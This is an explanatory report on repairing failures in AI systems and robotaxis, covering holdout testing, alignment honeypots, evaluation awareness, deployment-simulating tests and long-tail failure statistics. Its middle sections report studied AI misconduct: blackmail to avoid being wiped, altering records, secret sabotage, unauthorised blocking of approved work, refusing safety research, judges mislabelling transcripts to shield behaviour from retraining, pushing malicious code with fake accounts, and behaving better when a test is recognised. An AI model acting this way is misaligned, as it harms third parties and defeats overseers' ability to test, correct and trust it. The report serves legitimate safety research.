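If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the plan should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and leaving the change out. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That exception is reasonable for a cause like a loose cable, but a manufacturer could keep looking for such causes and retesting until the change passed. The FDA also asks how newer data will replace older data as patients and equipment change, and whether there is a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

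The Congressional Research Service notes in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* that the guidance is nonbinding. A manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan, however, may be selling an illegal device, and the FDA can seize the device or go to court. None of the FDA's questions is specific to medicine, and a robotaxi regulator could ask most of them about a repair to how the vehicles respond to school buses.

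### Withholding a dangerous failure from training

Holding out incidents for testing can make the released system less safe. If cars have driven into floodwater in ten incidents and engineers train on only seven, the released car may fail in a way that training on the other three would have prevented. Someone could be hurt because the developer wanted a better estimate of how well the repair works. The evidence that varied examples help a repair carry over to new situations strengthens this objection, since each withheld incident removes some variety.

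Developers can hold back some failures for testing and still limit the harm from not training on them. They can keep cars away from flood-prone roads, as Waymo did, and test the driving model in a simulator with that restriction switched off. If they have ten incidents, they can also train on seven, test on the other three, and then retrain on all ten with the same method before release. The test result is evidence about the method, but the final version still needs regression tests and a silent comparison because retraining can introduce new errors.

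Three other arrangements differ in what they withhold and for how long.

| Arrangement | How it works | Data withheld from training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release of test cases | Each new incident serves as a sealed test for one release, then joins the training data | Recent incidents, for one release cycle | The repair misses the newest failures when they may matter most |
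| Independently collected variants | The system trains on every incident, and a separate team gathers new cases with the same cause | No known incident | The variants may be too easy or rest on a wrong diagnosis |
| Rotating test sets | The developer keeps several sealed sets and uses a different one for each release | All the sealed incidents, until the developer retires a set | Each set is smaller, so each estimate is less precise |

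Delayed release suits failures that keep arriving, such as jailbreaks. A developer that updates a filter every few days loses little by holding back last week's attacks, and newer attacks are a more realistic test than old ones. The delay is harder to justify for a car whose software changes every few months.

Rotating between sealed test sets addresses adaptive reuse because the team learns less about any one set, but smaller sets give less precise estimates. If a system passes all 120 incidents in a single set, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 2.5%. If those incidents are split into four sets of 30 and each release is tested on one, the bound for a release that passes all 30 is 9.5%. Scores from different sets also aren't directly comparable, so the developer has to run both the old version and its replacement on each new set.

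For rare and severe failures, it is usually best to test on independently collected variants, because the system can then train on every known incident. The team that collects the variants should work from a description of the hazard without seeing the training clips, and should use different places, vehicles and equipment. If the training and test teams use the same simulator, its errors will appear in both sets of data. When only one incident exists, holding it out for testing is almost useless, because a single pass is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%. The developer should train on that incident and find test cases elsewhere.

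## When training makes a failure harder to detect

A held-out test shows whether a system can handle new cases, but only in settings like those in the test. Suppose a developer films all the training and test clips of stopped school buses in the same parking lot. A car could learn to stop for buses only in parking lots. It would pass the test on buses it had never seen, and the measured failure rate would fall, but the car would still drive past stopped buses on the street.

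Retraining can also remove the visible sign of a fault without fixing the rest of it. A chatbot trained not to flatter people might stop complimenting them but still agree with everything they say. Likewise, a language model that can tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) can behave better in tests than it does elsewhere.

All of this can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. If all the training cases look alike, a model that always behaves well gets the same score as one that behaves well only in situations like those, just as several rules for stopping fit the fire-engine clips.

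### Anthropic's blackmail test

The most informative experiment on this problem started from a test in which a model works as an email agent for a fictional organisation. The emails reveal that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe the model with his superiors' approval, and that he is having an affair. The model can accept the decision or threaten to expose the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the short version of the research, reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

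In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several repairs on Claude Sonnet 4, another model of that generation. They measured misconduct as an average over three honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave. One was the blackmail test, and the other two gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first tried to repair the model by training it on scenarios with the same structure as the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these, including one in which a model could avoid being shut down by sabotaging a competing AI. The researchers ran the model on them, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well, and trained it on those. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every training example showed the model passing up a very similar chance to misbehave.

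Next they changed the replies by giving the model an extra instruction while it wrote them, for instance to act openly and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training. In the new replies, the model made the same choices but was more likely to explain them in terms of ethics and values, and training on these replies worked much better.

The last dataset was less similar to the test. In its conversations, a user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automatic defences should do without human approval. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave.

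| Training data | Amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Average misconduct on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

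A developer with only these three tests would see no difference between the last two models, except that one needed 28 times as much data. Kutasov and colleagues also used a held-out audit, an automated assessment that covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on honeypots did not reduce misconduct in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall result of those they compared. They call training close to the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

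The same pattern appeared in released products. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

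Making the training data unlike the test was not enough. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewriting of the advice, misconduct on the honeypots rose to 19%, little better than with no added training. The quality of the reasoning evidently mattered a great deal. It may also explain part of the difference in the audit, because Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, while the honeypot replies had no such step.

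### Chat training that didn't reach agents

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original blackmail to a gap in the safety training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of that training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for agents that could send emails and change files.

To check this explanation, the researchers ran a scaled-down version of the safety training on a smaller model. Its misconduct as an agent fell slightly and then levelled off early. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training chats, the model improved faster on the honeypots, even though the tools were never useful for the user's request and a human was still present in every conversation. The gain was small, but it came from changing only the setting in which harmful requests appeared.

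Researchers call this kind of misconduct context-dependent because the model behaves well in one setting and badly in another, even though the right choice is the same in both. An evaluator who tested Claude 4 only in chat could have missed most of the problem.

A model's behaviour can depend on something as small as the name a scenario gives the AI. In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI was called "Claude" than when it had a randomly chosen name, though it still misbehaved often. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as fictional AIs tend to behave. If so, safety training had tied the good behaviour partly to a character called Claude. Opus 4.5 still had a similar gap, giving different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself.

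### Training on documents about good and bad AIs

Anthropic tried to change these expectations by training models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large collection of this material reduced the failure rate on the blackmail test from 65% to 19%, and the advantage persisted through later reinforcement learning.

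OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Midtraining is a stage between a model's first training on large amounts of text and its later training on tasks. OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. The first trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the good action, the second on 230,000 in which they choose the bad one, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that could obscure differences between them.

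On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the three versions ranked as expected. The differences shrank on textbook questions. In more realistic chat tests, the version trained on documents about good AIs mostly scored about the same as the one trained on documents about bad AIs, and in tests of agents all three had similar averages. A developer who had used only the multiple-choice questions would have judged the method a success.

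In the chat tests, both sets of documents produced scores at least as high as no documents. If a model learns by imitation, stories about misbehaving AIs should not improve its behavior. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment in any form may make the subject more salient to the model. It also warns that the documents may have made the models better at noticing tests, which the experiment did not control for.

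The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. Blackmail was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good documents clearly beat its bad ones. Anthropic also used different material, centred on the principles it wanted Claude to follow, and combined it with safety training. Quantity probably doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic's largest collection had over 300 million. OpenAI's result is good evidence that a large set of morally instructive documents won't always improve an agent.

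### Other failures after the blackmail score reached zero

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other misconduct in simulated workplaces and found it in models from several companies.

In one scenario, a founder who is closing his company asks an agent to tidy up records that show a suspicious payment to himself. Claude Opus 4.6 altered the records in 8 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in 1 of 20, while some competitors' models did so nearly every time. In another, a research agent objects to an experiment its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model did this, but in 13 of 20 runs Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

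A third finding matters for repair because developers increasingly use models to decide which records count as failures. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the right label was "non-compliant". The researchers also told the models that the developer would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train this behaviour out of future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of its judgements. When the researchers instead told it that the "compliant" label would have this effect, its error rate on the same transcripts fell to 3.3%.

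A judge that does this in a real data engine would keep some failures out of both the training set and the failure count. Stricter definitions helped. With them, Opus 4.8 gave the right label 92.2% of the time, while several other Claude models often declined to label at all. Teaching a model to reason about ethics might encourage this fault, since the judges were weighing the moral effects of their labels, but the study has no comparison that could test this.

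These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced misconduct, adjusted them against particular models, and chose refusals that Claude was especially likely to defend. The results show that a perfect score on one test covers little of an agent's conduct, but they don't show that the blackmail repair caused any of this behavior.

### AISI's replay of a real incident

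In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, its actions affected real people or organisations outside the exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press him into accepting it. AISI reported that no real-world harm followed.

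Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case from just before the attack, using simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its own work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

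The model did much better when asked directly. After about four edits, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its actions did not match those answers, so a repair that improves what a model says about a situation may not change how it acts in that situation.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 new simulated exercises, each with an opportunity to attack someone outside the task.

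| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
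| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might attack, and OpenAI's later models did attack more often.

The drop from Mythos 5 to later Claude models may not reflect a successful repair, because the later models suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not conclude that better alignment caused the drop. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

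### Better conduct or better recognition

A little arithmetic shows why attack counts can't settle the question. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, *r* its rate of misconduct when it does, and *u* its rate when it doesn't. The measured rate is

M = a × r + (1 − a) × u

In real use there is usually no test to recognise, so a model misbehaves at a rate close to *u*. The models below are invented, and none of them misbehaves when it recognises a test (*r* = 0).

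| Model | Recognises the test (*a*) | Misconduct when it doesn't (*u*) | Measured rate (*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2% | 60% | 59% |
| New version with better conduct | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| New version with better recognition | 98% | 60% | 1% |

Both new versions score 1%, but one would misbehave 60 times as often as the other in real use. A real model's rate of misbehavior could fall anywhere between theirs.

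Counting only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test won't solve the problem if models recognise tests without saying so. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers. The remaining runs may also be unusual. If a model fails to notice a test mainly when the temptation to misbehave is weak, its good conduct in those runs is little evidence of how it would behave when the temptation is strong.

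Training can raise *a* without anyone intending it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker reports that some alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness in OpenAI's o3. Awareness also rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of a larger reinforcement-learning run. So a developer can't assume that only training on tests has this effect.

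Recognising a simulation doesn't always improve behaviour, either. A model may attack targets more readily if it believes they are simulated. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate could overstate how often it would attack real people. But Mythos 5 had claimed that real people were simulated based on very poor evidence, such as a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count misconduct as important evidence when a model states that its surroundings are simulated.

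### Tests built from real use

One remedy is to make tests hard to tell from ordinary use by building them out of it. OpenAI calls such tests production evaluations. Some use conversations chosen because they reliably provoke a fault such as deception. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, instead used a random sample, which can also show how common a fault will be:

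1. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. Other models checked the replies for 20 known kinds of misconduct and looked for new ones.
4. After release, the researchers repeated the measurements on real conversations and compared them with the forecast.

As a check on how recognisable these tests were, separate copies of GPT-5.2 sorted conversations into real use and tests. They classified between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Conventional tests were recognisable by obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

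The method's forecasts got the direction of change right for 12 of the 13 kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between their test environment and the real product.

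A random sample of one million conversations will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Old conversations can't show what people will do with abilities that the old model lacked. The checks for deception rely on the model's written reasoning, so a developer who penalises suspicious reasoning in training may remove the evidence while the deception continues.

Agents are harder to test in this way because they act on files and networks that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents inside OpenAI, the researchers had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original code and past tool results. When a model was shown a real and a simulated record and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected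 from guessing. Without access to the code and past results, the figure was 11.6%.

Outsiders rarely have such data. Williams and colleagues repeated the chat experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to detect a large change in how often a common fault occurs.

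### Changing the cues

An evaluator can expose good conduct that depends on a feature of the setting by changing that feature while keeping the right choice the same. The labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues is a good example to follow, because they changed one sentence about consequences and kept the transcripts and the correct label fixed. For an agent, an evaluator could change its name, the available tools, the length of the task or the style of the instructions.

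An evaluator can also make the opposite change, adding an obvious sign of testing to a realistic case in which the model misbehaves. If the model then misbehaves less, its behaviour depends on whether it recognises that it is being tested, and its scores on recognisable tests are probably too good. If its behaviour doesn't change, recognition is a less likely explanation for those scores, though the model may already have guessed that the original case was a test.

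Evaluators can only vary the cues they think of. UK AISI has gone further by building its own test environment, which simulates the work of a coding agent inside an AI company. Greater realism leaves fewer cues a model can use to recognize a test, but evaluators still have to measure how many remain.

### Measurements inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can try to change its recognition of tests directly. They compare the model's internal activity on texts that look like tests and texts that don't, and find a pattern that separates the two. Then they subtract that pattern while the model runs and see whether its behavior changes. In the formula above, this lowers *a* without changing the scenario.

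Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models the company had trained on honeypots. The model's measured misconduct on existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but when they partly suppressed the pattern, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. As Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts, Anthropic had already reported that the model was far better than its predecessors at recognizing when it was being tested.

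This is stronger evidence than a count of suspicious remarks, because the researchers changed the model's recognition of tests instead of only observing it. But the 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of misconduct in real use. Subtracting a pattern can disturb other parts of a model's thinking, so researchers need to compare its effects with those of random changes of the same size. The true rate could also be higher if the pattern captures only part of what the model uses to recognise tests.

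### Auditors who haven't seen the repair data

People who know how a developer repaired a fault tend to test for that fault. Auditors who haven't seen the repair data have no reason to focus on it, and may find problems that the developer wasn't looking for. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research, a behavior that a blackmail test can't reveal.

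Outside auditors are less independent if they use the developer's tools. Anthropic published Petri, which uses one model to create a simulated world and test another model in it. Lynch and colleagues used it for their scenarios, and AISI used its own version for the replay, with Claude Opus 5 running the simulation and classifying the results. If a developer trains on scenarios from a public tool, the scenarios in an outside audit with the same tool may again resemble the repair data. Automated auditors can also share the models' biases. Lynch and colleagues found the same motivated mislabelling in Petri's auditor when they asked it for a verdict, so people should check a sample of its judgements.

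Auditors also need the model from before the repair, so that they can write new tests and run them on both versions. If the old model fails the developer's test and the new one passes, but both fail the auditors' tests equally often, the repair has mainly changed the result of the developer's test.

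## Estimating how many failures remain after many repairs

After many rounds of repair, a developer will want to know how many failures are still to come. The number of recorded incidents is an imperfect guide because it can fall for reasons unrelated to repair. Suppose a robotaxi company records 120 failures one year and 60 the next. Any one of three changes could have halved the count.

| | Trips | Failures per 1,000 trips | Share of failures recorded | Records |
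|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200,000 | 1.0 | 60% | 120 |
| Fewer faults | 200,000 | 0.5 | 60% | 60 |
| Less exposure | 100,000 | 1.0 | 60% | 60 |
| Weaker detection | 200,000 | 1.0 | 30% | 60 |

The failure count can also rise while the cars improve. If the company ran three times as many trips at half the failure rate, it would record 180 failures.

Detection can be poor even for crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), on its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, found that Tesla doesn't learn of every Autopilot crash. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report. Tesla's count would therefore fall if crashes became milder but no less frequent.

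To interpret a trend in recorded failures, a developer needs the number of trips in each situation and an estimate of how many failures go unrecorded. Running the old and new versions on the same random sample of recent trips removes the need for both, but the sample will seldom include rare situations.

### Common faults and the long tail

Even a real fall in the failure rate doesn't show how many faults remain, because some faults cause trouble far more often than others. In a 1984 study in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*, Adams modelled how often individual software faults would affect users. He found that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a small number of frequent faults, which turned up early. For most faults found after the code had seen hundreds of months of use, a typical user did better to wait until a fault caused a problem before installing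 the fix.

One reason is that a fix can introduce new faults. Suppose a fault would affect a user once in 1,000 years, and the fix has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that strikes every year. The fix prevents 0.001 problems a year and adds 0.01. (It may still be worthwhile if the old fault could kill someone and the new one would only be a nuisance.)

Repairing the most common faults first works well when a few faults cause most of the harm and people keep using the system in the same way. It works badly when there is a long tail, meaning a huge number of situations that are each very rare but common together. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two cases in which a self-driving car meets an unsafe "surprise" once in a million miles, and the developer tests it for a billion miles.

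Suppose 1 billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises. The developer can't tell from that total whether there are 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000 rarer ones. If there are 100 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the developer sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the developer sees about 1% of them, and fixing those only increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

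Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slide about the real world. He is more confident in a recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he argues that robotaxi companies can't collect enough rare cases and have in effect admitted this by relying on remote workers. But he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and concludes that every mistake not caused by faulty equipment involves one. Under this definition, even a frequent failure counts as an edge case. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses about 1.5 times a week in one Texas district, so that failure was not rare in the sense his 2018 argument requires.

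*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends coping with a long tail by building a car that can tell when it is facing something new. The car can then slow down or ask a remote worker for help, even if it never trained on that situation. This protection fails if the car is wrongly confident or the worker gives a wrong answer, as one did in Austin.

### Repairing groups of failures at once

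Another response is to repair whole failure families, including members nobody has seen yet. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to argue for this approach. In the model, a system starts with *M* scenarios it can't handle. In each round, one of the *M* scenarios comes up at random. If the system fails, the developer tries to repair the failure and succeeds with probability *p_R*.

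When *s* scenarios remain, the chance of meeting and repairing one in a given round is *p_R* × *s*/*M*, so the average wait is *M*/(*p_R* × *s*) rounds. Adding up the waits from *s* = *M* down to 1 gives the expected number of rounds needed to repair everything:

single repair: (M / p_R) × H_M

where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. Now suppose that the scenarios fall into *K* equal groups, and that a successful repair fixes every scenario in the group. If such a repair succeeds with probability *p_P*, the expected number of rounds is

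group repair: (K / p_P) × H_K

The table shows the model's results for 1,000 scenarios in 100 groups of ten. The backlog is the number of failures the developer has seen but not yet repaired.

| Method | Chance that a repair succeeds | Rounds needed | Repair attempts | Largest expected backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single repair | 50% | 14,970 | 2,000 | 250 |
| Group repair | 10% | 5,190 | 1,000 | 230 |
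| Group repair | 2.5% | 20,750 | 4,000 | 530 |

Single repair is slow mainly because the last scenarios take a long time to appear. The first 500 repairs take about 1,385 rounds, while the last ten take about 5,860. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, because a collector has the same difficulty finding the last few coupons in a set.

Group repair needs fewer rounds if its chance of success is above about 3.5%. However, most rounds involve no repair, because the system already handles the scenario that comes up. If the effort goes into diagnosing failures and retraining, the number of repair attempts matters more than the number of rounds, and group repair needs fewer attempts only if its chance of success is above 5%. Each group attempt may also take more work, since it has to cover ten scenarios.

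Above the same 5% threshold, the backlog under group repair eventually becomes smaller than under single repair and stays smaller. Chang and colleagues write that group repair leaves a backlog no worse than single repair even when every group contains just one scenario. By their own formulas, the backlog would be worse in that case, because they assume that a group repair is less likely to succeed than a single repair.

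In the model, the developer also has to wait for a failure to recur before trying again. Real engineers keep the recording and can retry immediately. If they retried during the quiet rounds, even group repair with a 2.5% chance of success would finish in about 4,000 rounds. Single repair would still take about 7,500, because all 1,000 scenarios would have to appear first. The best argument for group repair is therefore that developers don't have to wait for every rare failure to happen.

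### The proposed test space

To find the groups, Chang and colleagues propose a "test space", a map of the conditions that a system must handle. Developers would build it from written requirements, such as safety guidance and a driver's handbook, without needing any driving data. It would work roughly like this:

1. A language model extracts factors from the documents, such as yielding to public-service vehicles or driving in low visibility.
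2. Developers represent the factors and their relationships mathematically, for example as embeddings or a graph.
3. Software identifies the factors in each field failure and places the failure on the map.
4. Developers look for weak regions, including conditions in which nobody has recorded a failure.
5. They decide whether each weakness calls for more data or a better way of training.

This is a research proposal, and Chang and colleagues list open problems at every step. A test space made from documents will also omit hazards that the documents' writers didn't think of. On their project page, Chang and colleagues add that the space must change as the conditions of use change.

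They also accept that single repair can be the better choice when a failure needs an immediate fix, when a task has a short and complete list of possible errors, or when failures share no useful causes. It may also be better when group repair is vastly harder. Vague and shifting goals are another difficult case. They give the example of a generator meant to produce viral memes, where users' reactions may be the only reliable guide.

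### Assumptions behind the comparison

The model gives every scenario the same chance of occurring, but the faults in Adams's data varied widely in frequency. When frequencies vary this much, single repair removes the most common faults early, so the failure rate falls faster than the model predicts, although the rarest scenarios take even longer to appear.

Repairs in the model also never break anything. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it favours both methods equally, but the damage from real repairs could differ between the two methods. Group repair may require fewer updates, but each update may change more of the system's behaviour.

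The model also assumes that the developer knows which group a failure belongs to and that each failure has only one factor. But Chang and colleagues' own example, a fire engine parked across a highway at night, involves three factors: public-service vehicles, flashing lights and low visibility. If engineers retrain the system for low visibility when the lights caused the failure, they may repair the wrong group.

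The most important assumption is that a repair can fix a whole group at once. Chang and colleagues choose values for *p_P* rather than measuring it, and their model doesn't allow for partial successes. The experiments described earlier show that repairs often carry over to close variants. There is much less evidence about cases that share a cause but look different. Without a measured *p_P*, a developer can't tell which row of the table applies.

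### The fire engine and the staged school-bus test

Chang and colleagues illustrate their argument with two Tesla cases. In February 2023, a Tesla hit a fire engine that was blocking a California freeway with its lights flashing, and the Tesla's driver died. Chang and colleagues suggest that Tesla probably patched this scenario, because they know of no later reports of fire-engine crashes. They cite a 2025 case as evidence that the underlying fault remained. By their account, the same driving system had a "potentially fatal crash" at a parked school bus.

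Their source for the school-bus case describes a staged test. Dnistran (2025), in *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies*, reports that the Dawn Project, which campaigns against Tesla's software, ran the test eight times. Each time, the car passed a stopped school bus and hit a child-sized dummy crossing the road. It braked to a full stop, but too late. The test may well reveal a dangerous fault, but no child was hit and the car did not crash into the bus.

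The two cars also used different systems. The 2023 crash involved a 2014 Model S running Autopilot, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026). The staged test used a new Model Y running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and NHTSA counted crashes involving an earlier version of that software separately. Because the case was settled, no jury will decide who or what was responsible for the 2023 crash.

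For the fire-engine crash, Chang and colleagues cite KGO's *Tesla that hit fire truck in deadly I-680 crash in Walnut Creek* (2023), which reports that driver assistance was on but doesn't mention a repair. A lack of later reports could come from less exposure or weaker detection, not only from a repair.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles, according to Fortune (2024). The next month, Tesla sent out an update to improve detection of such vehicles. If the 2014 car in the fatal crash had received that update, the crash would be a case of a known failure recurring after a repair.

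NHTSA also describes a real crash in North Carolina in March 2023, in which a Model Y seriously injured a child near a school bus. That was only about a month after the fire-engine crash, so it is poor evidence that a repair had failed to carry over. The paper therefore has no documented example of a group repair that would have prevented a later crash, although its mathematics doesn't depend on any of these cases.

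### Estimating how many failures will be of new types

Developers can check for a long tail by counting the types of failure that have occurred exactly once. If there are *f₁* such types among *n* recorded failures, the Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

If 120 of 500 failures are of types seen only once, about 24% of the next failures will be of new types. This estimate comes from treating each of the 500 failures in turn as if it had happened last. Its type would have been new in exactly those 120 cases.

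The estimate can distinguish Koopman's two cases. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, almost every kind appears several times in a billion miles, so the estimate is close to zero. If there are 100,000 kinds, almost every surprise over that distance is the only one of its kind, so the estimate is about 99%.

The estimate also gives a rough limit on what known repairs can achieve. In the example of 500 failures, perfectly repairing every known type would reduce the failure rate by about 76%. The remaining failures would all be of new types and would occur at about 24% of the old failure rate. Any further reduction would have to come from repairs that also work on types nobody has seen.

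The estimate is usually fairly accurate in large samples. *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing, cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/*n* for *n* failures, so the typical error for 500 failures is less than 4.5 percentage points. A bound that holds with 95% confidence is much looser. For 500 failures, the one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) allows an error of about 23 percentage points in either direction, however common or rare the failure types are.

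The estimate also depends on what counts as a type of failure. "Hitting a stopped vehicle" may have happened 40 times, while "hitting a yellow tow truck in light rain" has happened once. Finer definitions create more types seen only once, which raises the estimate. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show a related effect with body-worn movement sensors. When they divided 14 activities further by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, they got 78 states, and the share of use in states with too little data rose. With even finer divisions, about 95% of use fell in states with fewer than five examples. That figure measures how scarce the data is, and a model may still handle many of those states correctly.

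For repair, it makes sense to define failure types by cause and to settle the definitions before counting. Misdiagnosing a failure will still affect the estimate, since treating two causes as one hides a type.

Good–Turing also assumes that the recorded failures are a random sample of the failures in use. Red-teaming and triggers break this assumption because neither samples failures at random. *STADS* limits its claims to errors within the search space of a fuzzer, a program that tests software with large numbers of generated inputs. Similarly, an estimate based on driving in Phoenix can't show how many new failures a car will have in snow. When the mix of situations changes, the developer has to collect a new sample.

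If a developer checks the estimate every day and stops testing when it looks low, the final estimate will tend to be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks, though it still requires random samples from a fixed distribution.

### What a run without failures proves

When a system has passed every test, there are no types of failure to count. Instead, the developer can use the upper bound given earlier for a perfect run. For large *n*, it simplifies to

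95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 independent trips without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the car fails on no more than about one trip in 1,000.

Many language-model tests are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a perfect result on 520 harmful prompts is consistent with a failure rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of answering 313 prompts without a failure.

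Showing that a car has fewer than one critical mishap per 100 million miles takes about 300 million test miles without one. In his slides, Koopman recommends testing for three to ten times the target distance, which here is up to a billion miles.

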